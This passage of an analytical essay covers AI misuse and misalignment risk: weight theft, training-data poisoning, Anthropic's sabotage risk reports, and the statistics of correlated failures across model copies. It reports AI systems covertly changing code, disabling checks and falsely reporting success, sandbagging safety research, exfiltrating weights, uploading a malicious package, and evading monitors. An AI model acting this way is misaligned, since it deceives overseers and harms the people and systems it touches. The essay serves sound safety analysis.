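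The strength of the design is that people had to do real laboratory work. A model that answers every written question correctly may still leave a novice unable to keep cells alive. But the trial tested beginners, so it reveals little about how much the same models would help a trained team, and it covered only the models available during one summer.

That second limitation has already mattered in computer security. An earlier RAND study of people attempting hacking tasks found no statistically significant benefit from AI, and participants almost never succeeded at the harder challenges. A year later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI as of April 2026 made hacking capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Agents had started doing the work themselves instead of advising someone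 who struggled with it. The same change may come more slowly in biology, where a person still has to handle the equipment, but a null result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

In August 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models for anyone to download, OpenAI had its own researchers play the attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how they further trained the larger gpt-oss model to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a procedure called malicious fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. In biology, the fine-tuned model was perhaps slightly ahead of other open-weight models.

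Few criminals could match OpenAI's staff, computing power and knowledge of the model. If OpenAI tried hard and failed, most attackers using similar methods would probably fail too. So the simulation, unlike the novice trial, is informative about a range of weaker attackers.

If the novices had done much better with AI, there would have been good reason to worry about ordinary people immediately. Even if OpenAI's retrained model had passed the threshold, that alone would not have shown that an ordinary criminal could do the same.

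The simulation has two gaps. Its tests measured how well a model performs on set tasks, not whether a person could use it to cause harm. OpenAI could also only try the training methods available in 2025. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take an open model offline, because people can copy it and pass it on. An attacker in 2028 can therefore use newer training methods on the weights that OpenAI cleared in 2025.

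Developers who keep their weights private can measure how much work it takes to get past their safeguards. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a safety case built on this measurement. Hired attackers try to get a model to misbehave, and the developer records how much effort they need. The developer then uses the result to estimate how many real attackers would give up when faced with that much work. The developer has to keep updating the estimate, because attackers find new methods and more people start trying.

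### What copying gives an attacker

All these analyses grade attackers by strength. With frontier models, the harm an attacker of a given strength can do also depends on how many copies of the model there are.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. The computing for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and for Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. According to RAND, a thief would then need only computing power and the model's basic design, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. RAND estimated that running a model in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, 1,000 copies each producing 100,000 tokens a day would cost less than $500 a day. After one successful theft, the thief can run as many copies as the hardware allows, without the developer's monitoring.

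Copying also changes how much work it takes to get past safeguards. Suppose a skilled group spends 200 hours finding a way around them. Most other attackers would give up if they had to repeat that work, but once the group publishes its method, the next attacker may need only ten minutes. The same method will usually work on every copy with the same weights and safeguards.

A developer that runs all the copies on its own servers can offset part of this advantage, because it can change the safeguards for all of them in an afternoon. It cannot do this for copies run from weights that were stolen or that it has released.

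An attacker can also act before any copies exist, by planting material in a model's training data. RAND's list leaves this out because it covers only theft. In a study published in October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give any of them a hidden flaw. Affecting the largest model took no more documents than affecting the smallest, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much data.

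If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, larger models are no harder to tamper with in this way, and even an OC1 attacker could write enough documents. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to tamper with. The study did not test whether an attacker could get the documents past a developer's filters and into the training data. The flaw was also mild, making the model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared, and today's frontier models are far larger than 13 billion weights. It remains open whether a similar number of documents could cause a more dangerous flaw, or whether later safety training would remove it.

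A flaw that did survive would be in the weights, and therefore in every deployment of the model. The attacker would not need to break into the companies that use the model, or even know that they existed.

Attackers can also use the copies that a developer offers to its customers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used copies of Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. This account comes from Anthropic, which makes the product that was misused.

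The case is hard to place on a scale that describes attackers by how many people they can put to work. A group of ten that directs hundreds of copies may have the labour of an OC4 operation without its spies, legal cover or access to communication networks. Analysts who still place such a group in OC3 will underestimate how many targets it can attack at once. Anthropic could ban the accounts once it noticed them because the copies were running under its control, but it would have no accounts to ban if a group ran the copies from stolen weights.

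## When the model itself is treated as the adversary

RAND's five classes all describe people who steal or misuse the model. A company whose AI agents write its code and run its experiments also has to consider harm that those agents do without anyone telling them to. The company has already given them much of the access that an outsider would spend months trying to get. Any estimate of how much harm they might do with it depends on assumptions about the model's aims, its abilities, what it knows about the people overseeing it, and how its copies relate to one another.

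### Four assumptions about a model

The mildest assumption is that the model is unreliable but has no aims beyond its task. A stronger one is that it has unwanted aims only in particular contexts (context-dependent misalignment). A still stronger one is that it has unwanted aims across a wide range of contexts (pervasive misalignment) and can hide them. The most severe assumption is that all copies of the model follow one hidden plan.

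| Assumption | Aim | Ability | Knowledge | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable, without aims | None beyond the task | Enough to do the task, with errors | The task in front of it | None, though copies may repeat the same error |
| Context-dependent misalignment | An unwanted aim in some contexts | Enough to act on the aim when it arises | The context in front of it | None |
| Hidden pervasive misalignment | An unwanted aim in most contexts | Can behave well in tests and cover its tracks | How people test and monitor it | None needed |
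| One hidden plan | One aim shared by all copies | Can also divide up the work | Also what other copies will do | By messages or by prediction |

Suppose a security check blocks one of the 1,000 coding agents. An unreliable agent might misread the error message and delete the check by mistake. Its mistakes aren't directed at a goal, so they hinder its work about as often as they help. An agent with context-dependent misalignment might switch off the check to meet a deadline, then report that the check passed. A copy that reviewed the same change without a deadline would object.

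An agent with hidden pervasive misalignment weakens checks in many kinds of tasks, with or without a deadline, but leaves them alone whenever a task looks like a test. The company can no longer count on a copy to object, because the copy has the same unwanted aim. In one possible plan, one agent leaves a small gap in a check, another recognises the gap during review and approves it, and a third uses it a month later. Each change looks harmless, so reading one agent's record would not reveal the plan.

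Copies of a model can have the same kind of goal without sharing one. If each agent wants its own work to score well, a reviewer that is scored on finding faults will expose the agent that wrote the code. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* raises the possibility that an AI's goals could be selfish to one task or one instance. Such an AI might take more risks, because it has no later chance to wait for. An analyst can infer one hidden plan from pervasive misalignment only by assuming that the copies care about the same outcome and can rely on one another.

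Context-dependent misalignment is the assumption with the most direct evidence. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe frontier models that, in high-stakes simulations, covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These case studies show that such contexts exist, but not how often they would arise in ordinary deployments.

### Anthropic's assumptions, from 2025 to April 2026

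*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. It put the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report in October with an internal review and a review by METR.

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* applied a similar analysis to Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. It defined sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a future catastrophe more likely. The cause could be a dangerous goal that the model pursues either persistently or occasionally, or an innocent mistake in a high-stakes situation. The report rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's company-wide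 *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, used the same threat model and gave the same rating.

The Opus 4.6 analysis concentrates on what Anthropic calls coherent misaligned goals. A model with such goals would pursue them flexibly across quite different situations and take opportunities to keep them from being discovered. It might, for example, routinely check whether an important task gives it a chance to disable its monitoring. Anthropic makes four claims against sabotage:

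1. Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals.
2. Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace and to carry out complex long-term plans.

Anthropic also lists mitigating factors for each way the model might cause harm and estimates how strong each one is, as METR (2026) notes in its review.

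Anthropic considers its case against context-dependent misalignment weaker because it depends more on which scenarios the company happened to test. But its definition of such misalignment includes the reassuring condition that the model would not act to further or hide the misaligned goal in other situations. This implies that the copies around a misaligned one would behave well and report what they saw. That is plausible if the trigger stays in one agent's context, as a deadline might, but not if the trigger is in the code that the reviewing copy also reads.

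Some of the evidence for the first claim depends on a similar premise. To check whether any training tasks rewarded seeking power, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 the training code and had it score each task from 0 to 100. No task scored above 18, apart from a few that it failed to assess. Claude Opus 4.5 was the immediate predecessor of the model under study, and Anthropic says the two are similar in training and capabilities. The two could therefore share blind spots.

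Evidence from models that Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned avoids this problem. In one exercise, researchers had to use heavy-handed methods to give a model a coherent bad objective and then needed intensive training to stop it from readily confessing. This suggests that small mistakes in training do not produce such models. But most of these studies used models between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were much less capable than those Anthropic uses now.

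Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, gave less weight to the good record of earlier models because capability had jumped more than in previous releases. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also removed "honest mistakes" from the threat model but kept harmful side effects of misaligned actions. February's threat model would have covered 1,000 copies innocently making the same disastrous error, but April's would not.

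The April analysis splits risk into the chance that a model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

The second probability should be estimated for a model that attempts harm after passing every earlier test. Such a model is not typical and may be unusually good at hiding. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model attempts harm. If the safeguards would stop 99% of its attempts, as they would for a typical model, the risk is 0.01%. If they would stop only half, the risk is 0.5%, which is 50 times as high.

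Anthropic also lists possible sources of misalignment. Training may reward bad behaviour directly, or reward mild misbehaviour that grows into something worse. Bad patterns may survive from pretraining, the early phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Examples that are harmless on their own may together teach the model something bad. An already misaligned model may also deliberately produce training data that looks good.

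Anthropic expects bad patterns left over from pretraining, or learned by accident from harmless examples, to depend on context. It sees no reason to expect them to be strategic or covert. Its main worry about them is that a context that reliably triggers a rare harmful action may also be one where the action can do real damage, a combination it calls "rare, but possible". Because copies of a model share weights, one such context could affect every copy that encounters it.

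### The formula for expected harm

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to July 15, analyzes misalignment in Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased system that is slightly more capable overall. According to thezvi's blog review *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report treats misalignment as a property of a specific computation in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have). Under this definition, one copy of a model can be misaligned while another copy with the same weights is not.

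The report separates two properties that February's phrase "coherent misaligned goals" had combined. Misalignment is coherent if it serves some goal or set of preferences, and pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is context-dependent if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss.

As thezvi points out, a model that misbehaves only when it is confident nobody is testing it counts as context-dependent, even though that condition may hold for most of the time it is in use. The analysis treats context-dependent misalignment as less worrying on the grounds that it is narrow, but in this case the misalignment would be both widespread and strategic.

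Anthropic defines risk as the expected total of catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that its safeguards do not prevent. Part of that total comes from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, and part from routes to catastrophe that Anthropic has not listed. The rest, which Anthropic calls covered risk, comes from misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm by a listed route. With K for known misalignment, P for unknown severe pervasive misalignment and C for unknown severe context-dependent misalignment, the formula is

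covered risk = p(K)·h(K)·u(K) + p(P)·h(P)·u(P) + p(C)·h(C)·u(C)

where p is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, h is the harm to expect if it does, and u is the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability, p | Harm if it occurs, h | Share not prevented, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
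| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Rated together with h: low | Rated together with p: low | Low |

The reassurance about pervasive misalignment rests almost entirely on its very low probability. Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm, and thezvi disputes even that, because unknown pervasive misalignment has by definition already escaped detection.

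The formula is correct by definition, but an expected total, like the coding agents' average of one dangerous change a day, can be the same whether copies fail independently or together. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful act. The expected number of harmful acts is 0.001 in both cases. If one act is enough for a catastrophe, independent copies are more dangerous, because the chance that at least one acts is about one in 1,000, compared with one in a million if they all act together. If the catastrophe needs ten copies to act at once, independent copies will essentially never cause it, while copies that always fail together still have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. An analyst therefore has to build dependence into h and u.

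Anthropic assumes that copies of a model are alike when it treats pre-release tests as evidence about every copy it later deploys. Once the model is in use, Anthropic relies on an argument about repeated attempts at misbehavior, assuming that the copies will not all escape notice together. Both assumptions can hold only if the model cannot reliably tell when it is safe to misbehave.

### Weak covert capabilities

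For this reason, the first claim in the August report is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company defines these as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit what they do. Its evidence is that the models do poorly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at selected moments.

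If this claim is false, many of the others fail, and thezvi says Anthropic acknowledges this. The absence of warning signs is evidence of good behaviour only if a misaligned model would have shown some. Much of the evidence that covert capabilities are weak comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and underperform. Despite doubts about some of the evidence, thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now.

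A model does not need to hide its actions if nobody is checking them. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 cases, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. thezvi objects that Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic had missed it until then, even though the models may have had very little covert ability.

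### Eight pathways

The August report lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, which also appear in the February reports. The April update dropped the two that involve other organisations, because Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to only a few customers. The right-hand column below is an inference from the descriptions and not part of Anthropic's list.

| Pathway | What it needs from other copies |
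|---|---|
| Holding back effort across much safety research ("diffuse sandbagging") | Many copies with the same inclination, but no messages |
| Undermining a particular piece of safety research | Possibly nothing |
| Hiding weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models | A later model that finds and uses them |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Possibly nothing, since training spreads the effect |
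| Copying its own weights out of the company and running independently | Possibly nothing at the start |
| Running for a long time inside the company without authorisation | Copies that keep pursuing the same aim |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | Depends on whether the effort is broad or targeted |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | Depends on whether the effort is broad or targeted |

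Diffuse sandbagging is an example of harm that requires correlated behaviour but no coordination. One agent that puts slightly too little effort into a safety experiment makes almost no difference. If every copy does so, the whole research programme slows down, and comparing the agents doesn't reveal the sandbagging because they all perform equally badly.

Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is complete enough that ruling out the eight pathways comes close to ruling out catastrophe from naturally arising misalignment. thezvi rejects this, arguing that defending against eight dangers you have prepared for is poor evidence that you can defend against one you haven't thought of. Success against the eight would be better evidence if Anthropic had built its defences first and only then checked them against the list.

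A related objection, from thezvi, is that the threat model focuses on deliberate harm, whereas much of the damage at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, before and during its agents' attack on the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do. A company that looks mainly for deliberate plots could miss a thousand agents causing damage while pursuing an ordinary goal.

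### Why "very low" became "low"

In August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but that it was allowing for greater uncertainty.

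Some of those incidents involved Anthropic's own models. The one that most worried the company was Mythos 5 going to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. If it did believe this, it made an honest mistake, which falls outside the threat model. But when researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. That fits context-dependent misalignment better than a simple error, though the two can be hard to tell apart even with the model's written reasoning.

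Raising the rating was the right decision, even if each of Anthropic's arguments still looked sound. They all depend on the assumption that the company would notice serious warning signs, and the incidents gave it reason to doubt that assumption, which weakens every one of the arguments.

Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review described the analysis as largely faithful but one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and it revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating, as The Next Web reports. The criticism suggests that the reviewer was not just approving whatever it read. But Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, so its review would provide very little assurance if it were pervasively misaligned and able to hide it.

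### Whether a plan can pass between copies

A single misaligned copy can usually do only limited damage, because it loses its context when its task ends. To keep a plan going after that, it has to leave something behind that other copies will read and act on. The February and April reports each have a section on what limits this kind of spread.

Anthropic's main argument in April was that a copy would have to form a long-term plan, pass it on and keep it unnoticed, which took more care and strategic competence than Mythos Preview usually showed. Monitors can also read most of what passes between copies. Redwood Research largely agrees with this assessment for current models and calls the analysis mostly good. It says no other company's risk report had explicitly discussed the problem for a particular model.

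Redwood Research does not expect the argument to hold for long, because models are getting better at planning and at finding security flaws. It also doubts that misalignment always needs a plan to spread, since a copy may continue a pattern of behaviour it finds in its context. It cites xAI's chatbot Grok as an example of an odd trait spreading during deployment. For a time in 2025, Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Misalignment that spreads this way could start in a context too rare to have appeared in tests before release, so the model would never have needed to deceive its testers.

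In a simple model of contagion, each affected copy influences R others on average. If R is below one, a single case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above one, the behaviour can keep spreading until there are no more copies to reach. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on R staying well below one, and letting agents read more of each other's work raises R.

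Spread between instances also creates a problem for the August formula, which gives context-dependent and pervasive misalignment separate terms. A model may have only context-dependent misalignment at release and pervasive misalignment a month later, with no change to its weights. Results from pre-release tests would then have been accurate at the time but no longer apply. Redwood Research had recommended adding such spread as a separate pathway, but the August list omits it.

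### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February to March 2026, divides the same problem into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the abilities a harmful act requires, motive is an aim that would lead a model to attempt it, and opportunity is the access and lack of oversight that would let the attempt succeed. An unreliable model without aims has no motive, and a model with context-dependent misalignment has one only some of the time.

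Copies of one model share almost all of their means, because these come mostly from the weights. Whether they share a motive depends on their contexts. The company determines their opportunities through the permissions it grants, which can differ from one agent to the next.

An analysis that treats the model as the adversary needs to state whether it assumes copies can pool their opportunities to cause harm. If one agent is only allowed to write code and another is only allowed to approve it, they can put a dangerous change into the product only by working together. Checking each agent separately would correctly find that neither could do this alone, but would miss the risk from the pair.

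### The argument from inability

A developer can avoid the question of motive with an inability argument like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) applies the idea to scheming, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing an aim the developer did not intend.

"Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness" tests for two abilities that it takes to be prerequisites for successful scheming. Five evaluations test stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Eleven test situational awareness, the ability to reason about oneself and one's surroundings in order to reach a goal. The paper argues that a model that fails these evaluations is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming in real use. None of the frontier models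 tested in 2025 showed concerning levels of either ability.

Like any inability argument, this one stops working as models improve, but until then it holds even if the model is pervasively misaligned and hiding it. Arguing that the model has too little access to cause harm is no longer much of a substitute. In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in its pathways, so limited access could not rule out any pathway.

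A safety case based on a model's inability has to test groups of copies as well as single ones, because it rests on the unstated premise that many copies cannot do what a single copy cannot do. Shared weights support this premise where the model lacks knowledge, since every copy has the same gap, but not for tasks at which the model occasionally succeeds. If one attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an evaluation with 20 attempts will probably record no successes, yet 1,000 copies trying independently will probably succeed at least once. Copies with different permissions may also complete a task in stages that none of them could complete alone.

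## What correlated failure means and how it is measured

Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. For two copies of a model, A and B, this means

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails).

Copies that fail independently still sometimes fail together by chance, with a probability equal to the product of their individual failure probabilities. Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than this. The usual reason is a common cause, a single fact or event that makes several copies fail, which can happen without any contact between them.

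A company has to estimate how correlated its copies' failures are to choose a fault bound or decide whether a second reviewer is worth adding. Engineers had ways to estimate such correlation long before language models existed.

### The beta factor

The simplest method, the beta-factor model, comes from hardware, where three pumps may wear out at different times but a flood stops all three. The model splits each component's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that make every component fail at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect each component separately.

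Take three reviewers who vote on a code change, each of them wrong 1% of the time. The vote goes wrong if at least two of them do. If they are independent, this happens with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.03%.

If a tenth of failures have a common cause (β = 0.1), all three reviewers are wrong together 0.1% of the time. Each is also wrong separately about 0.9% of the time, and the chance that at least two are wrong separately on the same case adds 0.024%, for a total of about 0.12%. If all failures have a common cause (β = 1), the vote is wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single reviewer.

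| Share of failures with a common cause | Error rate, three reviewers | Error rate, five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| A tenth | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

If reviewers fail independently, going from three to five cuts the vote's error rate thirtyfold. If they share a tenth of their failures, the two extra reviewers help very little, and no number of reviewers can bring the error rate below 0.1%. At that point, only reducing p (each reviewer's failure rate) or β (the share of failures in common) can improve the vote.

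The beta-factor model is crude because it covers only common causes that disable every component at once. Analysts of nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, with separate parameters for two, three or more components failing together, which they can estimate from years of operating records. To estimate β for its agents, a company would need comparable records of their mistakes, and the value might change with the next AI model or the next kind of task.

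### Some inputs are harder than others

A program with a design fault fails on certain inputs and works on all the others, so whether two programs fail together depends on which inputs they receive. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that a single correlation number could capture this, so they started from the share of programs that fail on each input.

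Imagine a large population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion whose program fails on input x. Pick two of the programmers at random. On a given input, each of their programs fails with probability θ(x), and since the two choices are independent, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet in use gives

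P(both fail) = E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var[θ(x)],

because the variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard (leaving aside inputs that practically never occur).

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate correlated failure with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The difference arises because both coins face the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

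The derivation also applies to copies of a language model, with random sampling in place of the random choice of programmer. Here θ(x) is the probability, over that sampling, that a copy answers input x incorrectly. Suppose a model always succeeds on 98% of inputs and fails half the time on the other 2%. Each copy then fails on 1% of inputs overall. If failures were independent, two copies would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.5% of all inputs, or 50 times as many.

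Voting doesn't reduce the error rate in this model. On a hard input, at least two of three copies fail with probability one half, the same as a single copy, so the vote also fails on 1% of inputs. A beta-factor model with the same rate of pairwise joint failures would have a β of about one half and a vote error rate of about 0.5%. The rate at which pairs fail together therefore doesn't determine how well a vote of three will work.

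Adding voters can make a system less reliable. If 60% of programs fail on some input, one program picked at random gets it wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three about 65% of the time, and a very large vote almost always. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which reliability peaks at seven versions and falls as more are added. They also prove that a vote is on average at least as good as a single program if no input makes more than half the programs fail.

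How much the independence assumption overstates reliability depends on how widely difficulty varies across inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Under the independence formula, five versions are enough to get below one failure in a billion. When the variation in difficulty is included, it takes seventeen. But nobody had measured such a distribution, so Eckhardt and Lee chose one that seemed reasonable to them.

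### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), the best-known measurement, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had already used pairs of such programs in an Airbus flap control system and in Swedish railway signalling, partly because they assumed the programs would fail independently.

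Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

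Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

The count of 1,255 understates the dependence because a test that eight programs fail counts only once. Counting every pair of programs that failed the same test gives 4,550 joint failures, compared with about 128 expected if the programs failed independently.

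The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved versions from both universities, so different training did not protect the programs from them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

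The experiment covered one small problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that using several versions may give less reliability than the independence formula predicts, and explicitly did not conclude that the technique is useless. Some of its supporters attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

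### The same test with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same missile specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million random cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

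Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every trio of the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they call strong evidence that the technique is useful. But if the programs had failed independently, the average for a trio would have been about 0.3.

The average also combines two very different groups. Of the 17,296 trios, 11,844 never failed, while the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a typical single program. A company that picked three of these programs at random would have had about a 68% chance of a system with no observed failures. Otherwise, the three programs it paid for would probably have been about as reliable together as a typical one alone.

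Researchers who want to compare programs of different quality need a measure that does not mistake poor quality for correlation. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, propose one that works on pairs. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, and the failures fall at random, they should share

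F₁ × F₂ / T

failures on average. Two programs that each fail 10 tests out of 100 should have one failed test in common. If they have six, the excess is more than five standard deviations. Two bad programs that each fail 50 tests should share 25 by chance, so 25 shared failures count as no correlation at all.

They also calculate how much reliability a vote would add if its members failed independently, and measure what fraction of that gain the vote delivers. Across 224 programming problems and twelve language models, votes among three and five programs delivered 43% and 44% of the gain. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, the figure was below 30%. Average reliability, meaning the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose only from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote among five.

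Tests like these can reveal strong dependence, but they cannot establish independence for very reliable systems. If two programs each fail on one in 10,000 inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail together on one input in 100 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher would take about 300 million tests with no joint failures. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems with extremely low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it either.

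### Shared inputs and shared weights

In all these experiments, the programs received identical inputs, but a thousand coding agents mostly work on different tasks. Their failures may therefore be independent, depending on what the company knows about the model's weights.

Let q(ω) be the average rate at which a model with weights ω fails on the company's tasks. Once the weights are fixed, two copies that receive separate, randomly chosen tasks do fail independently, and both fail with probability q(ω)². But before the company has tested the model, it does not know q(ω). The model may have a flaw or may not. Averaging over those possibilities, with p as the average failure rate, gives

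P(both fail) = p² + Var[q(ω)].

This has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's formula, but the variance is across the weights the model might have, not across inputs. Both kinds of variance affect copies that share an input and have unknown weights.

The two kinds of dependence call for different remedies. Giving copies unrelated tasks removes the dependence that comes from hard inputs, but every copy will still have any flaw that is in the weights. A company can reduce its uncertainty about the weights by testing the model to measure q(ω) accurately, but even if the model is perfectly understood, its copies will still fail on the same hard input.

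### The model that may be flawed

An average of ten failures from 1,000 copies working on unrelated tasks can arise in two ways. In the first, each copy independently has a 1% chance of failing. In the second, there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw. If it does, each copy has a 10% chance of failing, and if it does not, no copy fails.

| | Independent copies | Model that may be flawed |
|---|---|---|
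| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no failures | About 1 in 23,000 | 90% |
| Usual result | 4 to 16 failures | None, or about 80 to 120 |
| Chance of 50 or more failures | Practically zero | 10% |

A company that could investigate 20 failures a day would almost always cope if the copies failed independently. If they failed together, it would usually have nothing to investigate, but there would be a one-in-ten chance of about 100 failures every day until somebody changed the model. By contrast, a misleading passage that reaches every agent on one day in a thousand causes failures only until the passage is gone.

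The flaw would also be easy to find. A flawed model would have about a 0.5% chance of completing 50 trial tasks without a failure, so after 50 successes the company could lower its estimate of the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 0.06%. This works only if somebody can recognise a failure and the trial tasks include the contexts in which the flaw appears.

### How many independent copies is a thousand worth?

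Statisticians summarise this kind of dependence with the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the members of a group are. For failures, it is

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation ρ is zero if copies fail independently and one if they always fail together. In the example of the possibly flawed model, two copies both fail with probability 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. The average failure rate p is 1%, so ρ is (0.001 − 0.0001) / 0.0099, or about 0.09.

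That sounds small, but its effect grows with the number of copies. The variance of the overall failure rate across n copies is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective number of copies:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

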